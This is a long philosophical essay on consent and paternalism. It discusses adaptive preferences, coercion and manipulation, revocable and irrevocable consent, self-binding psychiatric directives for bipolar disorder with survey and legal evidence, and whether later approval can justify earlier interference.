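Other philosophers think that Sally's new values are suspect because someone else gave them to her. De Marco and Cyr note that the standard objection to this view is a version of the case in which a natural force has the same effect. If a brain tumour had made Sally cruel overnight, her cruelty would seem no more her own than if manipulators had caused it. For the same reason, Ellen's adviser should care less about what Ellen's parents intended than about whether she can now think freely about what they taught her. Their intentions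 matter more to how much we should blame them.

I don't think any of these replies settles the question for preferences shaped by upbringing. The bypassing test works well for sudden changes in adults, but a childhood contains thousands of influences that engage a child's reasoning to different degrees. *First among equals?*, an article on medical ethics, argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between normal autonomous preferences and inappropriately adaptive ones, especially one that clinicians could use. An adviser who has an hour with each applicant will find it at least as hard.

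### When discounting a wish is disrespectful

For most of Ellen's life, other people have decided what she wants. If the adviser now tells her that her refusal doesn't count because of how her parents raised her, the adviser is also deciding for her. This is the main objection to the flourishing test, which can count against a preference that the person understands and approves of.

Begon (2018), in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, considers the objection in the case of disabled people, many of whom deny that disability is a disadvantage. Routinely distrusting them is itself unjust, because it treats an already marginalised group as unreliable about their own lives. But people also adapt to mistreatment, and if we took every report of satisfaction at face value, we might never notice it. Begon therefore separates using a preference as evidence about someone's well-being from using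 it as evidence about justice. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, but that doesn't make it fair for a town to have no step-free stations. Likewise, Ellen may be right that she enjoys her days at home, but whether her husband should control all the money is a separate question.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) makes a version of the objection against feminists who hold that people are autonomous only if their social conditions meet a certain moral standard. Khader argues that this view has perverse results when autonomy is also what protects people from paternalism. Oppressed people would count as less autonomous, and so would have less protection from interference than others.

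Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her own approach, in which public institutions promote flourishing by deliberating with the people concerned, without denying their agency. On this approach, doubts about Ellen's preference would justify talking to her and giving her more options, but not simply overruling her. The reply is convincing as long as the institution is open to changing its mind. If the college has already decided that Ellen should work, it is still overruling her even if it consults her first.

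Some people also appear to have adapted their preferences when they are only choosing the best option available. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless may want safety as much as anyone does. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which such women are irrational or lack autonomy with theories on which accepting abuse can be a reasonable response to the alternatives. If Ellen is refusing the traineeship because her husband would throw her out if she accepted it, she needs somewhere to live, and questioning her values would be insulting and useless.

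Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, thinks that doctors face the same difficulty when patients request procedures under oppressive constraints. Doctors tend either to override the request for the patient's own good or to accept it at face value. Heidarifar wants them to ask first how the preference came to make sense in the patient's circumstances, whether the patient has realistic alternatives and, if not, what would have to change. Ellen's adviser might learn, for instance, that she has nobody to look after her children in the afternoons. Heidarifar accepts that these questions don't lead to a single answer, and a doctor still has to say yes or no. But the adviser can ask them without suggesting that Ellen's judgment is faulty.

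### What pressure does to consent and to evidence of welfare

Even if Ellen's refusal failed all four tests, the college would not have her permission to enrol her, because a refusal based on a lie is still not an agreement. At most, the adviser would have a reason to correct the lie and ask again, or to doubt that refusing is good for her.

A choice made under threat can reflect what is good for a person without giving valid permission. DeGrazia and Millum's *Autonomy* gives the example of a robber who says, "Your money or your life!" and a victim who hands over her wallet. She sincerely prefers losing the wallet to dying, and that preference is excellent evidence of what is good for her. But the robber has no right to the wallet, because the threat voids her consent.

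DeGrazia and Millum define a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off than they *should* be. Suppose a public pharmacist refuses to hand over medicine without a bribe. The patient is no worse off than before, but they are entitled to the medicine, so the pharmacist is coercing them. An offer can be much harder to resist than this threat without being coercive. If someone offers to pay for chemotherapy that your child needs and you can't afford, you will probably agree to whatever they ask. So having only one acceptable option does not show that a person was coerced.

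Manipulation can undermine consent without any threat. Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), covers flattery, nagging, gaslighting and emotional blackmail, and argues that ordinary manipulation works by getting people to make some kind of mistake. This suggests that manipulation voids consent when the mistake concerns what the person is agreeing to. If a doctor plays down the risks of an operation, the patient's consent is not valid, because the patient is mistaken about the operation itself. If the doctor only flatters the patient into a good mood, the consent may still be valid as long as the patient understands the operation.

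People can also be influenced in ways they have no chance to notice. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) begins with an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The company wanted to know whether this would change the emotions users displayed online, and it did.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two explanations of why manipulation is wrong. One is that it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity. The other is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about what would be good for them. The second objection would not apply to a manipulator who knew exactly what was good for someone, but the first still would. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. If he is right, the fact that manipulation helped shape a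 preference is not enough to discount it, and the adviser also has to ask what effect the manipulation had.

An adaptive preference can have the opposite effect to a robber's threat, because it can leave consent valid but be poor evidence of welfare. Suppose Ellen learns the truth about office work, understands the traineeship and is under no threat, but still tells the college to give her place to someone else. DeGrazia and Millum say that people act autonomously if they act intentionally, with enough understanding and enough freedom from controlling influences, and could have decided in the light of their own values. Ellen seems to meet these conditions, however she came by her values, so the college does not wrong her by giving the place away. But her contentment is weak evidence that she is better off without it, just as the fox's indifference is weak evidence that he would not have enjoyed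 the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that this is why many philosophers reject the view that well-being is happiness.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and good from the standpoint of another. At fifteen, Ellen would have seen a life without bookkeeping as a loss. By thirty-five she has friendships and skills that depend on being at home, so satisfying her present preference may be good for her even though her parents were wrong to instil it.

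The adviser should therefore tell Ellen the truth about office work, ask her again when her husband isn't there, and accept her answer. If she still says no, the college can offer her a place next year. It should not enrol her against her will in the hope that she will be grateful later, partly because the training itself might produce the gratitude.

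## When an earlier instruction may override a present refusal

Some people, unlike Ellen, ask in advance for their refusal to be ignored. In a video that went viral in 2013, a woman called Jessica is about to try a canyon swing with a hundred-metre drop. She is terrified and keeps telling her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He pushes her anyway and laughs. Viewers called him a monster, but Jessica later told an interviewer that she had asked him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and she was glad he had done it.

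In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) argues that Clayton still wronged her, because nobody can give up the power to withdraw consent of this kind. The conclusion also matters for psychiatric patients who write self-binding directives, because they are trying to give the same kind of consent.

### Why the latest answer usually counts

Most people would agree that Jessica was free to change her mind, but it is hard to explain why. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines a man, Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he worries that he isn't cool enough and calls it off. Even though the friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the last moment and regains it afterwards, it would be wrong to pierce his ear. But if Alfred had promised to help the friend move house, he could not cancel the promise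 just by changing his mind. Dougherty asks why consent doesn't work in the same way.

According to Dougherty, autonomy doesn't settle the question, because Alfred's earlier decision was his own too. The distress people feel when others override them doesn't settle it either. If a woman withdraws her permission for you to cross her lawn, you wrong her by crossing it even when she is out. If the Alfred of each moment were a separate person who could speak only for himself, last week's Alfred could not consent on behalf of today's Alfred, but he could not make promises on his behalf either.

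Dougherty's own explanation rests on comparing a rule that lets people withdraw consent with one that doesn't. If nobody could withdraw consent, people could rely on each other's plans, but they would also be stuck with their mistakes. For example, a man in love might tell his boyfriend to come into his home whenever he likes, and still be bound by this a month later when the two are bitter enemies. People could work around either rule. Alfred can promise to pay a penalty if he backs out of revocable consent, or, if consent is irrevocable, he can make it conditional on still wanting the piercing on the day. Dougherty thinks forgetting to add such a condition would be more dangerous than forgetting to promise a penalty, but doesn't regard this as decisive.

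The stronger argument is that you can usually find out whether someone consents now by asking them, whereas finding out what they agreed to last week depends on memory. Suppose a woman invites a man home for sex after several drinks, and then changes her mind. If consent were irrevocable, his permission would depend on exactly what she had said in the bar and whether she had meant it conditionally. If he ignored her refusal, he could claim that he had misunderstood her earlier. If her present answer counts, he has no permission once she refuses, whatever she said in the bar.

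These are reasons for having a general rule, so they are weaker in some cases than in others. Dougherty makes an exception for some binding contracts, such as a lease that stops a landlord from evicting a tenant at will, because the terms are written down and the tenant relies on them. A self-binding directive is also written down, which removes much of the doubt about what the patient agreed to. But it concerns the patient's body, where Dougherty thinks people most need to be able to change their minds.

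### Fear, information and the body

Sun goes further than Dougherty on other people's access to our bodies. She first argues that nobody knows enough to give irrevocable consent. A shopper should check a sweater more carefully if the shop doesn't take returns. Similarly, consent that you can't withdraw requires more information than consent that you can. Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings and still not have known how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares this to agreeing to wear a particular dress, unaltered, in a year's time. You may know everything about the dress, but you can't know whether you will be pregnant or still like the style. On this view, Jessica's consent was valid only until she withdrew it.

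Sun's second argument applies even to someone who knew exactly what to expect. She holds that the power to consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy. By this she means that our bodies are where our own experience meets the rest of the world. A terrified person feels what others do to her whether or not she is reasoning well, so she still has a claim to refuse it. Sun thinks this explains why children should have some control over what happens to their bodies before they can make autonomous decisions.

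Dougherty and Sun disagree about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in agony, begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because a present refusal defeats earlier consent only if the refusal is "well-formed", meaning the person is in a suitable state of mind to refuse. Sun thinks carrying on looks like a violation. She points out that if someone agrees to sex knowing they will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to continue, a partner who ignores them commits rape, because their fear doesn't cancel their refusal.

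Sun adds that we should set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, because acting on someone's body without permission wrongs them in a way that holding back does not. This is convincing for sex and canyon swings, where nothing terrible happens if the other person stops, but less so in psychiatry, where a patient can die if doctors hold back.

Sun denies that an earlier agreement amounts to consent, but she accepts that it can be right to commit a suicidal patient to hospital while they plead to go home. She thinks the family and doctors who do this act rightly but still infringe something that matters, so guilt is fitting. If she is right, staff who follow a directive cannot simply tell the patient, "You agreed to this." They also need to show that treatment was necessary, and they may owe the patient an apology.

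### Which Odysseus to trust

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Odysseus to trust. There are at least four reasons to trust the Odysseus who gave the order before hearing the Sirens' song.

Four considerations bear on whether Odysseus's order to keep him tied to the mast should override his later plea for release. The first is decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. If the Sirens' song destroys that ability, his plea is not a decision that competes with the order. The second is reflection, since he had time to think when he gave the order and had not yet heard the song. The third is stability, since he wants to get home both before and after the song. The fourth is experience of being under the song's influence, which he lacked when he gave the order.

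Two variations on the story help to test these grounds. In the first, from *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007), Odysseus is an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens. Penelope has dinner waiting and he wants an early night, but he knows that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them. He expects to act on that new preference without becoming irrational.

Elster thought that someone in Odysseus's position should use a precommitment that is easier than resisting without help, such as taking a different street home. Verbeek replies that a decision can sometimes be enough. People make plans because they have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, and plans only help if people don't reopen them without new information. The shouting from the bar isn't new information, because Odysseus expected it. He also has a reason to stick to his plan, because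 he doubts the judgment he will make with his friends calling to him.

Expecting one's preferences to change is not always a reason to doubt one's later judgment. Verbeek's example is Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that older boys start to like them. It would be silly for him to swear off girls for life, because he expects a real change in what is good for him and has no reason to think that he will judge it badly at sixteen.

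In the bar story, Odysseus has capacity throughout, but reflection and probably experience favour the earlier decision. That seems enough to make walking on sensible. It does not follow that a colleague he had asked for help could drag him past the door. Verbeek's argument is about what Odysseus has reason to do himself, and a person may need much less justification to hold himself to a plan than others need to hold him to it.

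Dougherty discusses a version by the philosopher Andy Egan in which the colleague's problem is more serious. The song of Egan's "Subtle Sirens" gives Odysseus a temporary new preference without driving him mad, and he calmly and rationally asks the crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks that a crew who refused would in effect be kidnapping him. But when Dougherty put the case to a philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep Odysseus tied up. The vote can't settle the question, but it suggests that many people care about more than whether the person is reasoning well.

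Perhaps the voters were influenced by how soon the song would end. In a different case, a monk of twenty, who has wanted to be a monk for years and thought about it carefully, asks the others in his monastery to lock him in if he ever tries to leave. At forty he calmly says he wants to go. Few people would think the others may lock the door, even if they expect him to regret leaving. Reflection and stability may justify reminding him of what he said, or asking him to wait a week, but they don't justify holding a competent man against his will.

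Using force to override a refusal seems to require at least that the person has lost the capacity to decide. But losing capacity only means that the refusal lacks its usual authority. The earlier instruction may still be a poor one, since the person could have written it carelessly or after a bad experience with one doctor. It deserves more weight if they thought about it, repeated it over the years and knew from experience what they were writing about.

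### A directive for mania

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a man who had all three. P, a 48-year-old former electrician, had had manic episodes since early adulthood, each lasting a few months, and had been in hospital about twenty times. When manic, he felt inspired and unusually able, but he also let strangers into his flat and confronted crack dealers. During one episode, people stripped the flat of everything he owned, including his bed.

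P's family could see an episode coming and would report it, but he would refuse treatment and seem in control, so doctors usually judged that he was not yet ill enough to treat against his will. For three years he had been asking them to step in sooner. He listed his warning signs, including fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. Although he said he hated being detained, he wanted compulsory admission when these signs appeared, "even if I seem to still have some control".

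Sun's argument from information is much weaker here than in Jessica's case, because P had been through mania and forced treatment many times, whereas Jessica had never stood on that cliff. P could also answer Mill's demand for personal experience better than Odysseus could. Sun's argument from bodily integrity still applies in full, because knowing what it is like when staff hold you down doesn't make it less intrusive.

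The difficult part is deciding when a directive should take effect. Gergel and Owen want this to happen only when the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Their view follows the idea of precedent autonomy, which holds that the wishes a person had while competent keep their authority after the person loses competence. People usually lose capacity during mania. In one study, 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Such patients may reason fluently and still be unable to see that what they know about the illness applies to them. They often regain capacity in about a month.

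But those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, whereas P wanted help at the first signs. Since mania usually comes on gradually, he might still have capacity when he starts talking fast and quoting the Bible. If the doctors treat him then, they override a competent refusal, as Egan's crew would. If they wait until he has clearly lost capacity, his belongings may already be gone. Gergel and Owen hope that a capacity assessment designed around the individual patient can narrow this gap. For example, an assessor who had read P's list might ask him why he had once thought "bible-bashing" was a danger sign and whether he still did. If he couldn't connect the warning to his present state, that would be evidence of lost capacity even if he argued well.

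### How the law has handled directives

The Netherlands first gave self-binding directives legal force in 2008 and replaced the rules with a new law in 2020. Gergel and Owen note that under the 2008 law, doctors did not have to find that a patient had lost capacity before using a directive. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the position in three countries as of 2023.

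| Country | Could patients arrange their own compulsory treatment in advance? | What had to happen in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, from the age of 16 | Staff needed legal authorisation, which could take over four weeks |
| Germany | No. They could refuse treatment or agree to it in advance, but could not set their own conditions for forcing it on them | The patient had to meet the ordinary legal criteria for forced treatment |
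| England and Wales | No. They could ask for an assessment when certain symptoms appeared and their capacity was probably impaired | Two doctors and a specialist social worker had to agree that admission was necessary |

In the Netherlands, a patient had to have capacity when writing a directive, and prepared it with the professional treating them. An independent doctor checked the patient's capacity. The directive had to state which circumstances called for treatment, what the treatment should be, how long compulsory treatment could last, and when it must stop. Countries change these rules, so anyone writing a directive now should check the current law.

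A directive also needs a sensible rule for revoking it. It would do nothing for P if he could cancel it while manic, but if he could never cancel it, he would be in the monk's position. The rule could let him cancel it whenever he has capacity, though an assessor would then have to judge whether he has capacity when he says pleasantly, in what may be the first week of an episode, that he has thought it over. Asking P to review the directive every year while he is well would help, because if he had confirmed it in March, a sudden change of mind in April, along with fast speech and no sleep, would be easier to interpret.

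### What patients say about the idea

To find out how many other people want a directive, as P did, researchers sent a survey to the 20,134 people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. They asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that their advance care plan should be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea.

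*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed people's written reasons. It excluded 56 answers because it wasn't clear that the person had understood the idea, leaving 565. Of those, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected them. The 82% figure is higher than 77% partly because ambivalent people were much less likely to give a usable written answer.

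Among those who endorsed the idea, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Many described a definite shift, and some said they become a different person. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One person who already used such an arrangement said that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me."

About half of those who rejected directives had practical worries, for instance that a plan would go out of date. Forty percent objected that what people think when they are unwell can still be valid, and the same share objected that directives threaten their rights or self-respect. One respondent enjoyed being manic and found it productive. This person's most destructive behaviour came with severe depression, but they expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both the mania and the depression.

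These answers are good evidence that many patients want directives and can explain why, but the percentages should be treated with caution. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey (counting carers), and people interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to complete it. Most respondents were white British women, most were well educated, and nobody checked their diagnoses.

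The wording of the question may matter even more. It began with "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement, and it didn't mention force, so a respondent could have been thinking of a plan to stay *out* of hospital. Still, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained, so many knew what overriding a refusal could involve. Those who endorsed directives were also somewhat more likely to have been detained than those who rejected them (36% against 25%).

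Academic writers are more divided. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles and found that both sides appeal to autonomy. Supporters say that directives give patients more control over their lives, while opponents say they take it away. This is largely the dispute Pettigrew described over whether autonomy belongs to the self at each time or to the whole person. Opponents also argue that capacity is difficult to assess, and question whether the patient in crisis is the same person who signed. Stephenson and colleagues call for trials of directives that depend on capacity, with support for patients writing them and independent review.

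### The objection from disability rights

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the whole approach. As Gergel and colleagues explain, it has called for an end to involuntary treatment and mental capacity assessments. The committee regards mental capacity as a controversial idea that depends on social and political context. It argues that it is discriminatory to take away someone's legal right to decide because their decision-making is impaired.

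People who are furious or newly in love often make terrible decisions, but doctors aren't called to assess their competence. One survey respondent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". If only people with a psychiatric diagnosis can lose the right to change their minds, their right to consent is weaker than other people's.

One reply is that the same committee supports the right of disabled people to plan ahead, and P's plan is worth very little to him if everyone must drop it as soon as he becomes ill. Gergel and colleagues suggest that directives can be a way of *exercising* legal capacity. Gergel and Owen also argue that the objection confuses a person's standing as someone with rights, which never changes, with their ability to make a particular treatment decision, which can. This also applies to people without a diagnosis. If you hand a friend your car keys before a party and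 say not to give them back, the friend may keep them when you are drunk.

The reply is strong for people who write a directive freely. It is weaker for someone who never wanted one, and a survey majority cannot waive the rights of the minority. Nobody should have to write a directive, but pressure to write one can be hard to detect. One person who rejected the idea described their family as very controlling. Scholten and colleagues suggest including a neutral person in the drafting, such as a support worker who has been a patient. That might help the respondent who valued mania to write a directive covering only depression.

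### How directives fail in use

The survey respondents were mostly judging self-binding directives as an idea. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands who had experience with directives there: seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. They were mostly positive, as one would expect, since the researchers had looked for people who used directives and found the patients through their clinicians. Three of the seven patients also worked in mental health institutions.

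One patient said that without a directive she could not be admitted in time, because she never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary criteria. A psychologist said that one woman used her directive to ask for medication immediately, because waiting for it could double her hospital stay. Directives sometimes made force unnecessary, because staff could remind patients of what they had written and persuade them to accept treatment. But these are impressions from a few cases. The studies of directives described here record opinions and experiences, and do not compare patients with and without directives. Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but that evidence is about advance directives in general, most of which do not bind the patient against a later refusal.

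The most common failure is that a patient has no directive at all. Very few Dutch patients had one, even after directives had been available for more than a decade. Many professionals didn't know about them or thought they were too much work, and some patients had too little insight into their illness to plan for the next episode. One patient was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years and no one had told her.

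When there is a directive, staff may not be able to find it. In one case, a woman had asked in her directive to be given medication as soon as she was admitted, but the team that knew about this took a week to tell the ward.

People may also disagree about when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she admitted that it was hard to say where that ended and illness began. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was getting worse. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right. The sister had seen earlier episodes, but staff apparently trusted their own impression more. A directive could deal with this by naming whose warning should trigger an assessment.

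Even when everyone agrees, legal authorisation may take too long. A nurse practitioner described a case in which the patient had been consulted and the court accepted that treatment had to start at once, but authorisation still took longer than the three days it should have. Since a patient can deteriorate within a couple of days, staff may have to use ordinary emergency powers instead, and the directive has no effect. Some of the Dutch researchers have proposed that a psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts should apply together, and that a judge should hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would leave the judge little time to test whether the patient has lost capacity.

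Finally, the instructions may be impossible to follow. The chosen hospital may have no beds, or the episode may differ from the one the patient planned for. One man had asked for biperiden to treat his psychosis, but doctors usually give it for the side effects of antipsychotics, so his doctors probably thought relying on it would be bad practice. He believed they were refusing it because of the cost. He said that after twenty years he no longer expected psychiatrists to follow his instructions. A clinician who had reviewed the document with him while he was well could have told him then that his doctors would not treat his psychosis with biperiden.

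## What later approval can and cannot justify

Jessica was glad afterwards that Clayton had pushed her. A person's later approval of something others did to them is a retrospective endorsement. Someone defending Clayton could say that Jessica's endorsement gave him permission, despite what she was telling him at the edge, or only that the jump turned out to be good for her.

People who later approve of a decision made for them may mean that it was good for them or that others had the right to make it, and the case of Dax Cowart shows why the difference matters. In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned Cowart so badly that he repeatedly asked to be allowed to die. Doctors treated him anyway. He survived, blind, and later became a lawyer. He was glad to be alive but still held that the doctors should have respected his refusal. These views are consistent, because the treatment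 could be good for him even if the doctors had no right to decide on it.

### Permission that arrives late

Some philosophers think that later approval, which they call subsequent consent, can make the earlier act permissible. Gerald Dworkin suggested something similar for parents, whom he saw as betting that their children will one day see the point of their rules. Rosemary Carter defended subsequent consent at length in 1977. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reports her view that a person consents to interference for their own good if they agree beforehand, agree afterwards, or would agree if they were asked or learned some relevant fact.

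The last condition covers emergencies. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, applies the idea to Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. There is no time to warn him, so you grab him. Once he hears about the bridge, he will presumably say he doesn't mind.

Van De Veer objected that people who can give up a right keep it until they do. If you grab the man on Monday and he agrees on Tuesday, he still had his right on Monday, and it is hard to see how Tuesday's agreement could remove it retroactively. Van De Veer also pointed out that lightning might strike the man before he says anything, so whether you were allowed to grab him would depend on chance.

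Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, uses an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property and you later approve, the theft doesn't become a loan. Gunderson thinks later approval is more like forgiveness. He adds that a right to refuse would protect people very little if everyone had to wait to find out whether they would waive it.

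Chwang's general reply is that these objections apply equally to consent given in advance, which everyone accepts. He first distinguishes consent from gratitude. Chwang holds that consenting to something requires only that you *don't mind* it, meaning that you give up any claim to complain or seek compensation. You can therefore consent to something without wanting it, as when you agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant but want to go to your own.

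| What happened | Is the person glad of it? | Does the person mind? |
|---|---|---|
| A prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out there was a scorpion inside | Yes | Yes, you can still ask him to pay for the bag |
| A student cites Chwang's unpublished draft and asks permission afterwards | He had no wish for it | No |
| Clayton pushes Jessica | Yes | Apparently not |
| Doctors treat Cowart | He is glad to be alive | Yes |

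Chwang's account therefore gives a sensible answer about Cowart, who never consented, even afterward. Its implication for the student is less clear. He may have done nothing wrong, or he may have done something slightly wrong that Chwang forgave. Chwang himself wonders whether subsequent consent might just be forgiveness. If it is, his critics are right on the main point, because there is nothing to forgive if you already had permission.

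His answer to the lightning objection is better. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but someone forges her signature and the surgeon reasonably believes she agreed. If the surgeon needs her actual consent, he lacks it through bad luck, just as you do when the man from the bridge is struck by lightning. If he needs only good reason to believe she consented, he did nothing wrong, and neither did you. Critics can take either view, but they can't use one for prior consent and the other for subsequent consent.

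This deals with luck, but not Gunderson's worry about protection. A surgeon normally expects consent because the patient said yes, and she could have said no. Someone who relies on subsequent consent expects it because of what they know about people, and the patient can't cancel that expectation by refusing. If doctors could predict her well enough, she would be unable to refuse anything she would later put up with. Chwang accepts that, strictly speaking, the act of consenting gives nobody any power if expectations are what count.

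Kasachkoff also asked what happens if someone becomes grateful and later regrets it. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, and that nobody thinks the latest answer always counts most, since a sober refusal yesterday may count for more than a drunken yes today. Similarly, he argues that if a scientist brainwashes you into approving of an intervention, your approval counts for nothing, whether he does it before or after the intervention.

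The most serious objection concerns a man who has sex with women despite their refusal because he has good reason to think they will approve afterwards. This is rape, whatever the women say later. Chwang agrees that the man should not proceed, because in his view a refusal in sexual matters outweighs consent given before or after it. But he also suggests that if a woman neither welcomed the encounter afterwards nor minded it, the man was "arguably" permitted to proceed. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to doubt that not minding afterwards amounts to consent.

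Criminal law doesn't recognise subsequent consent. *It's Good to be Autonomous* (Witmer-Rich, 2011) discusses a puzzle that the legal scholar Peter Westen raised about this. Mill thought we should defer to people because they know their own interests best. If that were the only reason to care about consent, courts ought to take later approval very seriously, because people know most about whether something served their interests after it has happened, when they can see how it fits into their life as a whole. Witmer-Rich thinks the law makes more sense if being able to choose is itself part of a good life, a view he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, because approval after the event comes too late to give anyone that choice.

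Even if Chwang is right, a doctor who could have asked first deserves blame for relying on later consent. If the patient is awake and able to answer, treating him in the hope that he won't mind risks violating his right to refuse. The doctor is to blame for taking that risk even if the patient later approves, just as drunk drivers are to blame for driving even if they get home without hitting anyone. This blame doesn't apply when the patient is unconscious and there is nobody to ask.

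### "I'll be glad I did it"

Later approval looks more useful as evidence of what is good for someone. We often use our own future approval this way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes deciding whether to go to a film or stay in and work on a paper. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. The argument has four steps.

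1. If I do this, I will be glad I did. My gladness will be reasonable, and it won't rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I can predict that I will reasonably prefer something later, when my knowledge and judgment will be no worse than they are now, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should prefer now to do this.
4. So I should do it.

Harman calls the second step Reflection for Desires and argues that it is false. Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and be glad it exists. She may also realise that her education suffered and that she would have been a better parent at twenty-five. Her gladness is still reasonable, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen.

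The trouble is that she becomes attached to the child between the choice and the approval. Once the child exists, she has a reason to prefer the life with that child, but she had no such reason when she was choosing. A similar principle for beliefs may well be true. We want our beliefs to be true, and the truth doesn't change, so it makes sense to trust a better-informed later self. But reasonable preferences do change, because they depend partly on whom we love and who we have become.

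A seemingly simpler objection is that the girl will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits, she will one day love a different child and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the argument, because it would support both having a baby now and not having one. But people who expect to be happy either way tend to conclude that either choice is fine, and having a baby at fourteen is not fine.

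A preference can become reasonable over time for reasons other than attachment to a person. Harman borrows a case from Derek Parfit in which you face either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, you should obviously choose the Sunday operation. But if you wake up on Sunday unable to remember whether you have had the operation, you will hope that you had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Even if that hope is reasonable, it gives you no reason on Thursday to choose the Saturday operation.

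Harman's other main example is more controversial. Some deaf adults argue that because it is reasonable for them to be glad their parents didn't cure their deafness, nobody should give deaf babies cochlear implants, which allow many of them to hear. Harman thinks deafness limits a life enough that parents should choose the implant, though she thinks deaf adults are right to value themselves as they are. But even if she is wrong about how much deafness limits a life, the adults' gladness doesn't settle what to do for a baby, because deafness hasn't yet shaped the baby's character or friendships.

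Harman thinks predicted gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is better, because what makes us glad is often what made the choice better. For example, she would be glad to have worked on her paper because the work got done. The evidence is much weaker if the gladness would come from love for someone who is in your life because of the choice, or from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have become.

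Jessica's gladness meets this standard fairly well, since one jump probably didn't give her a new set of attachments. Cowart's is harder to assess. He may have been glad partly because of people and work he came to care about after the accident. But the alternative was death rather than a different life with its own attachments, so having things to care about was itself a large part of the benefit. His gladness doesn't show whether the same treatment would be worth it for the next patient, who might survive without finding anything comparable to care about.

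### People who would approve either way

A version of the same argument appears in public policy. A nudge steers people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another, such as when a canteen puts fruit at the front and cake at the back. A common test for a good nudge is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

According to Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), the test works when a nudge helps people get what they already know they want, for instance by making the options easier to navigate, or helps people who struggle with self-control resist temptation. In both cases, we can compare the result with a preference they had before the nudge. But the test doesn't give a single answer when people are content with whatever a nudge leads them to, or come to want it because of the nudge.

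Another of Harman's examples shows how this could happen. She imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She currently likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a little lazy. If she joined, she would become tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value those traits. Suppose a government enrols all school leavers in the reserves unless they fill in a form. A year later, most of those who stayed in say they are better off. If the government had instead required a form to join, most people would have stayed out, kept their old values and said that *they* were better off, so both policies pass the test.

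Joining the reserves might be a transformative experience, one that changes what a person values in ways they can't fully foresee. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the test is indeterminate for choices like this, because people may be happy whichever option they choose. Paul and Sunstein think asking directly about welfare might settle some of these cases. It may not settle all of them, since there may be no common scale for comparing a soldier's self-discipline with a civilian's independence.

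Pettigrew instead proposes a weighted sum, which would count both the recruits' old values and their new enthusiasm, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

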